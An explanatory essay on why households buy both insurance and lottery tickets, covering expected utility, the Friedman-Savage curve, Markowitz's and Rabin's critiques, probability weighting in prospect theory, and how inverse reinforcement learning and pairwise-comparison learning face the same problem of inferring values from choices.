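# Why people both insure and gamble, and why choices alone do not settle what people value

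## What does it take to learn what someone wants from what they choose?

Economists have long puzzled over why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. A household that insures its home pays a small, certain sum to protect itself against a large, unlikely loss. The same household may also buy a lottery ticket, paying a small, certain sum for a chance at a large gain. Both products cost more than they return on average. Buying insurance suggests that people dislike risk, while buying a lottery ticket suggests that they enjoy it. This puzzle is a test case for a wider problem in economics and machine learning, which is how to infer what people value from what they choose.

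### Who buys, and what it costs them

According to the Federal Reserve's *Housing* (2026), part of its report on household finances, only 6 percent of American homeowners had no home insurance in 2025. Mortgage lenders generally require insurance, so the choices of owners without a mortgage are more informative. Only 13 percent of these owners went without insurance, even though no lender required it.

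Gallup's *Fewer U.S. Adults Say They Gamble* reports that 31 percent of US adults interviewed by telephone in the summer of 2026 said they had bought a state lottery ticket in the past year, down from more than 40 percent between 2003 and 2016. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since people seem to admit to more gambling on a web form than to an interviewer. In Gallup's web survey, 53 percent reported gambling of any kind, compared with 45 percent by telephone.

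Lottery ticket sales have grown all the same. Simon (2026), in *Sales of Lottery Tickets Nearly Doubled and Prizes More Than Doubled*, reported US Census Bureau figures showing $104.7 billion in sales and $70.2 billion in prizes for fiscal year 2024, so players got back about 67 percent of what they spent. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, calculated that a $2 ticket for Mega Millions or Powerball, with jackpot odds of about 1 in 300 million, returned only 28 to 32 percent of its price on average. They put spending on all lottery games at $679 per household in 2019.

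Insurance returns a similar share of what people pay for it, though the share varies with the weather. In 2025, when no hurricane made landfall in the US, home insurance claims came to 53.5 percent of premiums, compared with 66 percent in 2024, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. A longer period is a better guide to the average. Across all property and casualty insurance, which includes cars and businesses as well as homes, the NAIC's totals for 2016 to 2025 work out to about 62 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. Most of the rest covers the cost of selling policies and settling claims.

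These figures would be less puzzling if different people bought the insurance and the tickets. Yang (2016), in *Three Essays on Applied Microeconomics*, examined 17,321 Canadian homeowning households surveyed between 2004 and 2009 and found that 53 percent had both gambled and bought voluntary life or health insurance. Almost 72 percent of those with life insurance had gambled, compared with 68 percent of the whole sample, so households with life insurance were only slightly more likely to have gambled.

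The link is stronger in American data. Li (2012), in *Gamblers as Personal Finance Activists*, found that 57 percent of gambling households paid for life insurance, against about 45 percent of other households. Among households that owned a home without a mortgage, gamblers were almost ten percentage points more likely to insure it. Li's survey missed many gamblers, since only 29 percent of households reported any gambling, less than half the share in a specialist survey. Li argues that this would shrink the measured gap, because the missed gamblers are counted in the comparison group. Neither study supports the idea that gambling puts people off insurance, or vice versa.

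### Expected utility

Economists usually begin with expected utility. A utility function, written u, is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such as a level of wealth, to represent how much a person values it. If a gamble leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theory holds that a person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Doubling every utility or adding ten to each would leave every choice unchanged, so choices depend on the shape of the utility curve and not on its unit or zero point, which are arbitrary.

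When utility is a concave function of wealth, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth, which is a concave function. They have $50 and face a fair coin toss that will either double it or take it all. The average outcome is $50, the same as not tossing, but the toss has an expected utility of 5, halfway between √0 and √100, while keeping the $50 has a utility of about 7.1. The person would therefore rather not toss. Since √25 is also 5, they would give up as much as $25 to avoid the toss, and this willingness to pay to avoid a risk is a demand for insurance.

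If utility is instead the square of wealth, the toss has an expected utility of 5,000 and keeping the money has a utility of 2,500, so the person tosses. They would give up the toss only for about $71 or more, guaranteed. This function is convex, meaning that each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, so the person seeks out fair bets.

The following pair of choices puts the puzzle in numbers. A person with $50,000 faces a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 and pays $110 to insure against it. The average loss is $100, so the policy costs $10 more than it returns on average. The same person pays $2 for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $1,000,000. The average gain is $1, so the ticket costs $1 more than it returns. (Real insurance is dearer than this, and jackpot tickets are worse value.) If the person maximises expected utility and we take each decision separately,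 the two purchases mean that

u(49,890) > 0.99 × u(50,000) + 0.01 × u(40,000)

and

0.999999 × u(49,998) + 0.000001 × u(1,049,998) > u(50,000).

A utility curve that is concave throughout cannot fit the second line, because a person with such a curve turns down even fair bets, and this ticket is worse than fair. A curve that is convex throughout cannot fit the first. For example, a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, a common concave choice, would pay up to about $111 for the insurance, and so would buy it, but would pay only about 15 cents for the ticket. A person whose utility is the square of wealth would pay about $11 for the ticket but no more than about $90 for the insurance, and so would buy only the ticket.

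### From choices back to values

So far we have started with a known utility function and worked out the choice. An observer has to infer the utility function from choices, which is not always worth the effort. A lottery operator can forecast next month's sales by extrapolating from last month's. Knowing what people value becomes useful when circumstances change in a way that has no precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it. Past sales could therefore reveal little about the effect of a lower tax, so economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used the estimates to simulate other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off,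 while raising revenue and cutting emissions.

An inference of this kind needs three things: the choices, the person's beliefs and a behaviour model.

To infer what someone wants from what they choose, an observer needs to know what else they could have chosen. When the Federal Reserve asked uninsured homeowners for their main reason for going without insurance, 43 percent said they could not afford a policy, 8 percent said no company would insure their home, and 15 percent said they insured themselves or preferred not to buy. Many homeowners therefore go without insurance for reasons other than a taste for risk.

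Beliefs matter because people act on the odds they think they face. The person with logarithmic utility would pay 15 cents for a one-in-a-million chance, but would happily pay $2 if they mistakenly believed the chance was one in 50,000. They would then buy both insurance and a lottery ticket, even with an ordinary concave utility curve. An observer who assumed they knew the true odds would infer the wrong utility function, even from a perfect record of purchases.

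The behaviour model is the assumed rule that turns values and beliefs into choices, including any errors. If the rule is that people always take the option with the highest expected utility, buying a single lottery ticket proves that the buyer preferred it to keeping the $2. A looser rule might allow for mistakes and make them more likely when little is at stake. A ticket loses its buyer only a dollar on average, so under the looser rule one purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer wants.

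### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Observers can fail to learn what a person values in two ways. One is that they have seen too few choices. Someone who buys the policy at $110 might also have paid $111 or $500, and a single purchase doesn't show how high they would have gone. Watching the same person respond to other premiums would narrow the range, and enough observations would remove almost all the uncertainty.

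The other failure persists however much data we collect. Values are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them uniquely (for a utility function, uniquely apart from the arbitrary unit and zero). Suppose a person buys the million-dollar ticket whenever it costs $3 or less and never when it costs more. Suppose also, for simplicity, that utility rises in a straight line with money. One observer concludes that the person believes the chance of winning is three in a million, which would make the ticket worth exactly $3. Another concludes that the person knows the true odds, values the chance at $1 and gets $2 worth of fun from playing. Both explanations imply the same choice at every price, so they are observationally equivalent for data of this kind, and ten million more sales would not help us choose between them.

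Different data might distinguish the two people. If the prize doubled to $2,000,000, the person with the mistaken belief would pay up to $6 and the person who plays for fun would pay up to $4. But this test works only if the fun is still worth $2 when the prize grows. If dreaming about two million dollars is twice as pleasant as dreaming about one, the second person would also pay up to $6, and the observer again couldn't tell them apart. Identifiability therefore depends on the observer's assumptions as well as the data.

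### How machines learn preferences

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to give programs goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, assigns a number to each state and action. It is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but hard to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to recover the reward function from the observed behaviour of someone who already does the task. It needs a record of the actions the person took in each state, an account of how actions lead to new states, and a behaviour model. The usual model assumes that the person chooses, perhaps with some random noise, to maximise the expected sum of r(s₀, a₀) + βr(s₁, a₁) + β²r(s₂,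 a₂) + …, where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. IRL then produces a reward function that would account for the recorded behaviour, and a program can pursue that reward in situations the record does not cover. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust also stress that IRL faces the same non-identifiability problem, because several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

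Learning from pairwise comparisons uses simpler data. People see two options at a time, such as two routes or two drafts of a letter, and pick the one they prefer. The learner uses these picks to give each option a score, often with a model that can also score options nobody has compared. The standard behaviour model sets the probability of picking A over B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. The learner looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, and treats picks of the lower-scored option as noise. If most people pick the lottery ticket over the $2, the ticket gets the higher score, whether they enjoy playing or misjudge the odds.

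### Four explanations

Economists have explained why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets in four ways, and more than one may be true of the same buyer. The first explanation, which Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948, relies entirely on the shape of the buyer's utility curve, which is concave over some levels of wealth and convex over others. The second is probability weighting, in which people know the odds but give outcomes decision weights that differ from their probabilities, so a small chance of a fire or a jackpot can count for more than its probability. The third is that the ticket is partly entertainment, and its buyer is paying for the pleasure of taking part as well as for the chance of money. The fourth is that at least one of the purchases results from a false belief, a miscalculation or a lapse of self-control, and the buyer would choose differently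 without that error.

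## Can one utility curve explain buying both insurance and lottery tickets?

In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Friedman and Savage kept expected utility theory but dropped the assumption that the utility curve bends only one way. They proposed a curve that is concave at low incomes, convex over a middle range and concave again at high incomes. Someone near the top of the first concave part has a reason to buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They insure because a house fire would push them down to where each dollar matters more, and they buy a ticket because a jackpot would carry them up through the convex part, where each extra dollar adds more utility than the last.

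### Why the curve bends twice

Schilirò (2017), in *Economics versus psychology*, lists the five facts that Friedman and Savage wanted their utility curve to fit. People prefer a larger certain income to a smaller one. People on low incomes buy insurance, they buy lottery tickets, and many buy both. Lotteries usually offer more than one prize.

Friedman and Savage interpreted the convex part of the curve in terms of social class. Their example was an unskilled worker who would refuse a fair gamble that could only make them a little richer or poorer than other unskilled workers, but might eagerly take one that offered a small chance of entering the middle class. On this interpretation, extra money brings diminishing returns until there is enough of it to move the worker into another class and a different life. They also considered a curve with several humps, one for each class. *A Survey of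 Bernoullian Utilities and Applications* (Adams, 1954) pointed out that this curve fits the facts no better or worse than the simpler one.

The last concave part of the curve is inferred from the fact that lotteries offer several prizes. Suppose an operator can afford to give back $1 per ticket on average, and could offer either a one-in-a-million chance of $1,000,000 or a one-in-100,000 chance of $100,000. If the curve were convex all the way up, the larger prize would add more than ten times as much utility as the smaller one, so buyers would prefer the longer odds. The same would be true of even larger prizes, so the operator would earn most by offering a single enormous jackpot. That real operators offer several prizes suggests that beyond some size, a bigger prize adds too little utility to make up for the longer odds. Strictly, this argument implies several prizes of the same size,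 the one that adds the most utility per dollar. Explaining prizes of different sizes requires another assumption, such as that buyers' curves differ.

Adams gives another reason for the curve to flatten, based on a problem Daniel Bernoulli tackled in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet most people would not pay even $1,000 to play. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth only about $4. But if the prizes grew fast enough, a person with logarithmic utility would pay any price to play. Only an upper limit on utility rules out every game of this kind, and a curve that keeps rising towards a limit must eventually flatten.

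### The two purchases in numbers

The person in the earlier example has $50,000 and pays $110 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, and $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $1,000,000. A utility curve made of three straight segments fits both purchases. Each additional dollar adds 2 units of utility below $49,000, 1 unit between $49,000 and $60,000, and 2.1 units above $60,000. The curve is therefore concave around $49,000 and convex around $60,000. It could flatten again above $1,050,000 without affecting either purchase.

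Paying the premium lowers the person's utility by 110 units. Without the policy, a $10,000 loss would lower it by 1,000 units for the first $1,000 and 18,000 for the other $9,000. A 1 percent chance of losing those 19,000 units is an expected loss of 190, so the person insures. Paying for the ticket lowers utility by 2 units. The jackpot would add 10,000 units for the first $10,000 and about 2,079,000 for the rest. A one-in-a-million chance of winning is therefore an expected gain of about 2.09 units, so the person also buys the ticket.

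Now suppose the person becomes $20,000 richer. Even after a $10,000 loss they would have $60,000, so every dollar at stake is worth 2.1 units. Because utility is a straight line over this range, only the average amount of money matters. Both products lose money on average, so the person stops buying them.

| Wealth | Purchase | Utility it costs | Expected utility it brings | Does the person buy? |
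|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Insurance | 110 | 190 | Yes |
| $50,000 | Lottery ticket | 2 | 2.09 | Yes |
| $70,000 | Insurance | 231 | 210 | No |
| $70,000 | Lottery ticket | 4.2 | 2.1 | No |

We can infer little from the original pair of purchases about how steep the outer lines are. Any slope above about 1.11 for the lowest part and above about 2.01 for the highest would fit those purchases.

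### The "as if" defence

Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying insurance, and that few buyers know the odds or could calculate an expected utility. In their reply, which Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, they claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". They held that the only test of this claim was whether it predicted accurately, so what people think they are doing, or what psychologists find out about it, was irrelevant.

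This defence works better for predicting what people buy than for learning what they value. If a person buys tickets because they overestimate the odds or enjoy the draw, a curve that predicts their purchases still passes Friedman and Savage's test, even though it misdescribes what they want.

In a second paper, in 1952, Friedman and Savage added indirect evidence for expected utility theory. The theory follows from a few axioms, or rules of consistent choice, that most people find sensible on reflection. Friedman and Savage took this as some reason to think that people obey the axioms. Starmer objects that a person can sincerely accept a rule and still break it, so the argument needs separate evidence that people act on the principles they endorse.

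In *Risky Curves*, Friedman and Sunder (2011; this is Daniel Friedman, not Milton) reviewed 60 years of attempts to estimate utility curves and found none that were useful for predicting choices outside the data used to fit them. For example, Hans Binswanger asked more than 100 farmers in India to choose among eight bets, which ranged from a certain 50 points to an even chance of 0 or 200. The curves he fitted to their choices did not predict which farmers would adopt new agricultural techniques. A similar study in the Philippines also failed to link farmers' choices in the experiment to their choices on the farm. A short game may be a poor way to measure a farmer's utility curve, but anyone who wants to use the curve would then need a better way to measure it.

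A 1955 experiment was more encouraging. Ward Edwards estimated utility curves for five male students and predicted their later choices between bets far better than chance. According to Friedman and Sunder, most of this success came from separate estimates of how the students judged probabilities. The students' utility curves were close to straight lines.

### Markowitz's objections

In *The Utility of Wealth* (1952), Harry Markowitz, a former student of Milton Friedman, found more specific faults with the curve. One is that it implies people in the middle range should be eager to make large, even bets. On the three-line curve, a person with $60,000 loses 1 unit of utility for each dollar of the first $11,000 they lose but gains 2.1 units for every dollar they win. They would pay up to about $2,900 for the chance to bet $10,000 on a fair coin toss. But as Adams reports, Markowitz observed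 that people generally refuse bets in which they could win or lose about the same amount, unless the sums are trivial.

The person with $50,000 does refuse such bets, because that amount lies between the two bends. Friedman and Savage also thought that most people had incomes in the concave parts of the curve, where even bets are less attractive. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A household that grows richer may have to pass through the middle range, where the curve implies that it would start seeking out large bets.

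The curve also makes the wrong predictions for the rich and the poor. It predicts that people far up the last concave part will never take a fair gamble, let alone an unfair one, yet some rich people gamble. It also predicts that people far down the first concave part will not buy lottery tickets. On the three-line curve, a person with $20,000 who buys a $2 ticket gives up about 4 units of utility for an expected gain of 2.08. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain why people on low incomes buy tickets. Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler, whom Schilirò quotes, later called Markowitz's illustrations "simple, clear, and decisive".

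Markowitz measured utility from a person's customary wealth, the level they are used to, instead of from zero, so the curve moves when that level changes. Just above customary wealth the curve is convex, which makes a small chance of a gain attractive, and higher up it is concave. Just below customary wealth it is concave, which makes people want insurance. Utility also has a lower limit, according to a summary of a talk at the University of Oxford, so the curve must level off for very large losses and is convex there. Markowitz also assumed that a loss lowers utility by more than an equal gain raises it, which is why people refuse bets that give them an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount.

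If the three-line curve moves in the same way, the $20,000 windfall only temporarily stops the person from buying insurance and lottery tickets. At first they still regard $50,000 as normal, so the curve stays where it was and they buy neither. Once they are used to having $70,000, the bends move up to $69,000 and $80,000, and they start buying both again. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later based prospect theory (1979) on gains and losses rather than total wealth.

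A moving curve explains more behaviour, but an observer needs to know what level of wealth the person considers normal. If someone stops buying tickets after a windfall, they may have a fixed curve or may not have adjusted to their new wealth yet. Records of what they buy over the following years could help distinguish the two.

### Can circumstances create the convex part?

Friedman and Savage attributed the convex part of the utility curve to people's tastes. Other economists have argued that it can come from people's circumstances, even if their underlying tastes make them dislike risk at every level of wealth.

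In *Why Do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* (1965), Yew-Kwang Ng pointed to purchases that people cannot make in small pieces. A person cannot buy half a car, so a few thousand dollars may be worth little to them until they have enough for a whole one. Suppose a person has $8,000, and their utility from everyday spending is the square root of the dollars they spend. A car costs $10,000 and would add 100 units. Keeping the $8,000 gives them about 89 units. A fair coin toss for $4,000 leaves them with either $4,000, worth about 63 units, or $12,000, which buys the car and gives them about 145 units in total. The toss is worth about 104 units on average, so they take it. Without a car to buy, the toss would average only about 86 units, and they would refuse it.

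Appelbaum and Katz (1981), in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function*, derived a similar curve from the returns on savings. They considered Friedman and Savage's curve ad hoc, because an economist can explain any behaviour by assuming a suitable taste for it. They started instead from the fact that wealth makes it easier to earn more. A person with assets can offer a lender security and so borrow on better terms. The costs of finding and making an investment are also partly fixed, so they take a smaller share of a large investment than of a small one.

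In their model, a person invests an amount A at a rate of return R(A), which is constant for small sums, rises over a middle range and is constant again for large ones. The person ends up with wealth of A × (1 + R(A)), and their utility U is concave in that final wealth. The utility of the original amount is therefore

V(A) = U(A × (1 + R(A))).

This function can be convex over the middle range if returns rise fast enough to outweigh the concavity of U. Calculus gives the condition. The rate at which the slope of V changes is

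V″ = U″ × (1 + R + AR′)² + U′ × (2R′ + AR″),

where one dash marks a slope and two dashes mark the rate at which a slope changes. The first term is negative, because the person dislikes risk. The second can be positive where returns rise with wealth, and V is convex wherever it is the larger of the two.

For example, suppose that by retirement, savings of $10,000 grow to $15,000, $20,000 to $40,000, and $30,000 to $120,000. If utility is the square root of final wealth, these outcomes are worth about 122, 200 and 346 units. A person with $20,000 would therefore bet $10,000 on a fair coin toss, even though they dislike risk to their final wealth, because the bet is worth about 234 units on average, compared with 200 for not betting.

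In both accounts, a utility curve inferred from gambling reflects people's circumstances as well as their tastes. If poorer households could borrow more easily, the inferred curve would change even if people's tastes stayed the same.

### Borrowing instead of gambling

Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott (1980) argued that a convex part of the curve gives people no reason to gamble if they can borrow and save. Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year, and for them any yearly spending between $30,000 and $70,000 is worse than some mix of those two levels. They could bet $20,000 on a fair coin toss and spend either $30,000 or $70,000. Or they could spend $30,000 this year, save the other $20,000 and spend $70,000 next year. If we ignore interest and impatience, saving gives the same average utility as the bet without the risk, and no lottery operator takes a cut.

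Hartley and Farrell (2002) replied in *Can Expected Utility Theory Explain Gambling?* that saving does not always remove the wish to gamble. Suppose the person in the example earns $40,000 a year instead. They have $80,000 to spend over the two years, which is more than they need to spend $30,000 each year but not enough to spend $30,000 in one year and $70,000 in the other. A fair gamble that leaves them with a total of either $60,000 or $100,000 would therefore make them better off on average. Hartley and Farrell found that when the interest rate exactly offsets people's impatience, people will want to gamble unless their income is one of a finite set of values. When the interest rate does not exactly offset their impatience, they will want to gamble at any income within a certain range.

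This reply explains an occasional gamble better than a weekly lottery ticket. Once the person in the example has either $60,000 or $100,000, they can divide the money between the two years and have no reason to gamble again. In an earlier version of their paper, Hartley and Farrell acknowledged that their basic model does not explain repeated gambling, and they appealed to imperfect markets to explain it, such as a gap between the interest rates for borrowing and saving. The gamble in the example is also fair, while state lotteries keep about a third of what players spend, so the benefit of a better spending pattern would have to exceed that cost.

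The borrowing objection has less force against explanations that already assume people cannot borrow freely. Someone who can get a car loan has no need to win a car in a lottery, but someone refused a loan might gamble for one. Crossley, Low and Smith (2016), in *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, tested this idea with British data on gambling wins, other windfalls and purchases of durable goods. If some people gamble to afford a large purchase, extra money should affect gamblers' purchases more than other people's. They found a stronger effect among winners, but only among those likely to have trouble borrowing. A general fondness for spending would not obviously produce that pattern. However, the data do not show how many players buy tickets for this reason, and households that win money may differ from others in ways that also affect what they buy.

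### Small losses and Rabin's theorem

Concave utility seems the least controversial part of the explanation for large losses, such as a house fire that takes away much of a household's wealth. People also insure phones, appliances and other things they could easily afford to replace. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin showed that concave utility of wealth is a poor explanation for caution about such small losses.

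Suppose a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If they maximise expected utility, winning $110 must add less utility than losing $100 would take away. On average, each dollar gained is therefore worth less than 10/11 as much as each dollar lost. Since the utility curve is concave, a dollar at the top of the range from $100 below their present wealth to $110 above it must also be worth less than 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom.

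Now suppose they would turn down the same bet at any level of wealth. Each extra $210 must then reduce the value of a further dollar by at least one eleventh. That value falls to less than 39 percent of its original level after $2,100, and to less than one part in 13,000 after $21,000. Extra wealth soon becomes almost worthless, so even an unlimited prize can add only a small amount of utility. Rabin's theorem implies that this person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the utility of wealth cannot explain why people refuse the small bet.

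The same reasoning applies to small insurance policies. Suppose a person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility faces a 5 percent chance of losing $500. The average loss is $25, and they would pay at most about $25.12 to insure against it. An insurer that pays out 62 cents of each premium dollar, the ten-year average in the NAIC's figures, would charge about $40. For concave utility alone to justify paying $40, a dollar would have to be worth about 40 percent less to the person at $50,000 than at $49,500. If people at every level of wealth bought such policies for the same reason, a dollar would lose more than 99 percent of its value to them over just $5,000. Concave utility could still plausibly explain insuring a house, where the possible loss is much larger, but small policies need another explanation.

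Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal (2008) extended Rabin's result to many other theories in which people evaluate gambles by their final wealth, so abandoning expected utility is not enough to avoid the problem. A theory based on gains and losses can explain why people refuse the coin toss, because its curve can bend sharply at present wealth, and the bend moves when wealth changes. If losses count twice as much as gains, losing $100 outweighs winning $110 at every level of wealth. This does not by itself explain the $40 policy, because the premium is also a loss. Either the buyer treats the premium as ordinary spending, or they give the 5 percent chance of losing $500 more weight than its probability.

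## Do people give small probabilities too much weight?

Concave utility could not justify paying $40 to insure against a 5 percent chance of losing $500. Probability weighting can explain the purchase if the buyer knows the chance is 5 percent but gives it the weight an 8 percent chance should get.

### From probabilities to decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky built this idea into prospect theory in 1979. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing. In their theory it is worth

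w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y),

where v is the value of a gain or loss and w turns a probability into a decision weight. Impossible events have a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1. Small probabilities have weights larger than themselves, and large probabilities have weights smaller than themselves.

Under this version of the theory, people could choose a plainly worse gamble. Suppose a 10 percent chance has a weight of 0.186, a 5 percent chance has a weight of 0.132, and value is proportional to money. A 10 percent chance of $100 is then worth about $18.60. If the prize is split into a 5 percent chance of $100 and a 5 percent chance of $99, the change can only leave the player worse off. But the split gamble is worth about $26, because two 5 percent chances together have more weight than one 10 percent chance.

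Kahneman and Tversky knew about the problem and assumed that people discard an obviously worse option before they evaluate the rest. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) say in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* that most economists found this fix ad hoc. The fix can also make preferences circular. The person in the example prefers the split gamble to a certain $22, and prefers the $22 to the unsplit gamble. But if they compare the two gambles directly, they see that the unsplit one is better and choose it.

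John Quiggin found a better repair in 1982, which was to apply w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The weight on an outcome is then

w(chance of that outcome or a better one) − w(chance of a better one).

In the split gamble, $100 still has a weight of 0.132. The chance of winning at least $99 is 10 percent, which has a weight of 0.186, so the weight on $99 is 0.186 − 0.132, or about 0.054. The two weights now add up to the weight on the unsplit prize, and splitting the prize lowers the gamble's value by about five cents, as it should.

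This is rank dependence, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank from best to worst as well as on its probability, so equally likely outcomes can have different weights. Tversky and Kahneman's later estimates give three equally likely prizes weights of about 0.34 for the best, 0.18 for the middle one and 0.49 for the worst.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, adopted this repair and called the result cumulative prospect theory. They weighted gains and losses separately, starting from the best gain and from the worst loss. The change matters for real lotteries, which offer several prizes. It makes no difference to a ticket with one prize or a policy that covers one possible loss, because a single prize or loss still has a weight of w(p).

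### Fitting the two purchases

Tversky and Kahneman used the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, each weight equals its probability. Smaller values of γ bend the curve into an inverted S, which is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. The median estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The shape reflects what Tversky and Kahneman called diminishing sensitivity. Raising a chance of winning from 0 to 10 percent, or from 90 to 100 percent, matters more to people than raising it from 30 to 40 percent.

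A common alternative comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*. In its simplest form it is

w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^α),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 again makes each weight equal to its probability. With any smaller α, people overweight chances below about 37 percent and underweight chances above it.

The person described earlier pays $110 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, and $2 for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining $1,000,000. If value is proportional to money, they buy the policy when the weight on the loss is above 1.1 percent, and the ticket when the weight on the win is above two in a million. The 1992 formula gives both outcomes more weight than that.

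| Purchase | Price | Weight needed | Weight from the 1992 formula | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $110 | 0.011 | 0.040 | About $397 |
| Lottery ticket | $2 | 0.000002 | 0.00022 | About $219 |

Probability weighting can therefore explain both purchases even if the utility curve is straight. But the formula gives the win more than 100 times the weight needed to explain the gamble. It implies that people would pay $219 for a chance worth $1 on average, which few people would do.

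The rest of Tversky and Kahneman's model reduces the excess but does not remove it. They estimated that the value of a gain is proportional to the amount raised to the power 0.88, so doubling a prize slightly less than doubles its value, and that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains. With these estimates, the person would pay up to about $28 for the ticket and $255 for the policy. Prelec's formula can produce a much larger excess. If α is 0.61 and value is proportional to money, the ticket is worth about $7,000.

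These figures mostly show why the formulas shouldn't be used outside the range of the data. Tversky and Kahneman reported a good fit for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and both chances in the example are below 5 percent. They also noted that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, and someone who ignores a one-in-a-million chance has no reason to buy the ticket.

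Much milder weighting would also explain both purchases. With an α of 0.98, which is close to no weighting at all, the policy is worth about $115 and the ticket about $2.03 under Prelec's formula, just enough for the person to buy both. The two purchases are therefore very weak evidence of how strongly someone weights probabilities. The $40 policy is a fairer test because a 5 percent chance is within the range of the data. Under Tversky and Kahneman's full model, people would pay up to about $41 for it.

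### Evidence from the laboratory

A person who buys a lottery ticket may be wrong about the odds. Laboratory experiments largely rule this out because the experimenter states the probabilities, so a participant who overvalues a 5 percent chance does so after being told the odds.

Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students in three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble and a list of guaranteed amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list narrowed down the amount the student found as good as the gamble. The median answers for gambles involving $100 show what they called the fourfold pattern.

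| Gamble | Average outcome | Median value to the students | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Gain of $5 | Gain of $14 | Seek it |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | Gain of $95 | Gain of $78 | Avoid it |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Loss of $5 | Loss of $8 | Avoid it |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | Loss of $95 | Loss of $84 | Seek it |

Of the two gambles with a 5 percent chance, one resembles a lottery ticket and the other resembles a risk people insure against. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole fourfold pattern. Students who put a high value on small chances of a gain also tended to pay more to avoid small chances of a loss. The correlation was weak, about 0.23, but it was positive, as probability weighting predicts. A general taste for risk would make it negative.

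The students' answers were noisy. When they valued the same gamble in different sessions, their two answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. They also received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this fixed payment by citing an experiment with several hundred people, in which those who played the gambles gave much the same answers as those who did not.

The lists of certain amounts can influence the answers. When Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues varied the middle options on such lists in an experiment with 550 participants, the estimates of risk preferences shifted. Even so, a review by Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012) describes a large body of evidence that people do not respond to probabilities proportionally.

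Some of the best evidence does not depend on estimating a utility curve. Tversky and Kahneman describe a pair of choices that Prelec studied. In the first, most people preferred a 2 percent chance of $20,000 to a 1 percent chance of $30,000. The second added a 32 percent chance of $20,000 to both options, and most people then preferred a 32 percent chance of $20,000 together with a 1 percent chance of $30,000 to a 34 percent chance of $20,000. Under expected utility theory, adding the same thing to both options cannot reverse a preference, whatever the shape of the utility curve. Probability weighting explains the reversal, because the difference between 1 and 2 percent matters more to people than the difference between 33 and 34 percent.

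Tversky and Kahneman found a similar reversal among 156 money managers, who chose between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. These bets had no stated probabilities, but 53 percent of the managers made a pair of choices that no consistent beliefs about the index, accurate or not, could reconcile with expected utility theory.

### Measuring weights and utility separately

Reversals of this kind show that people weight probabilities unequally, but not by how much. To measure the weights, researchers have to separate them from utility. *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (Wakker, 2023) explains that gambles with a single prize cannot do this. Suppose one person's utility is the square root of their winnings, and they give each probability a weight equal to its square root. They value a p chance of winning x at √p × √x, which equals their utility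 from receiving px for certain. A second person's utility is proportional to their winnings, and they weight probabilities accurately, so they also consider the gamble worth px. The two people make the same choice between any single-prize gamble and any certain amount.

A gamble with two prizes can distinguish the two people. If a coin toss pays either $100 or $200, the first person values it at about $167 and the second values it at $150.

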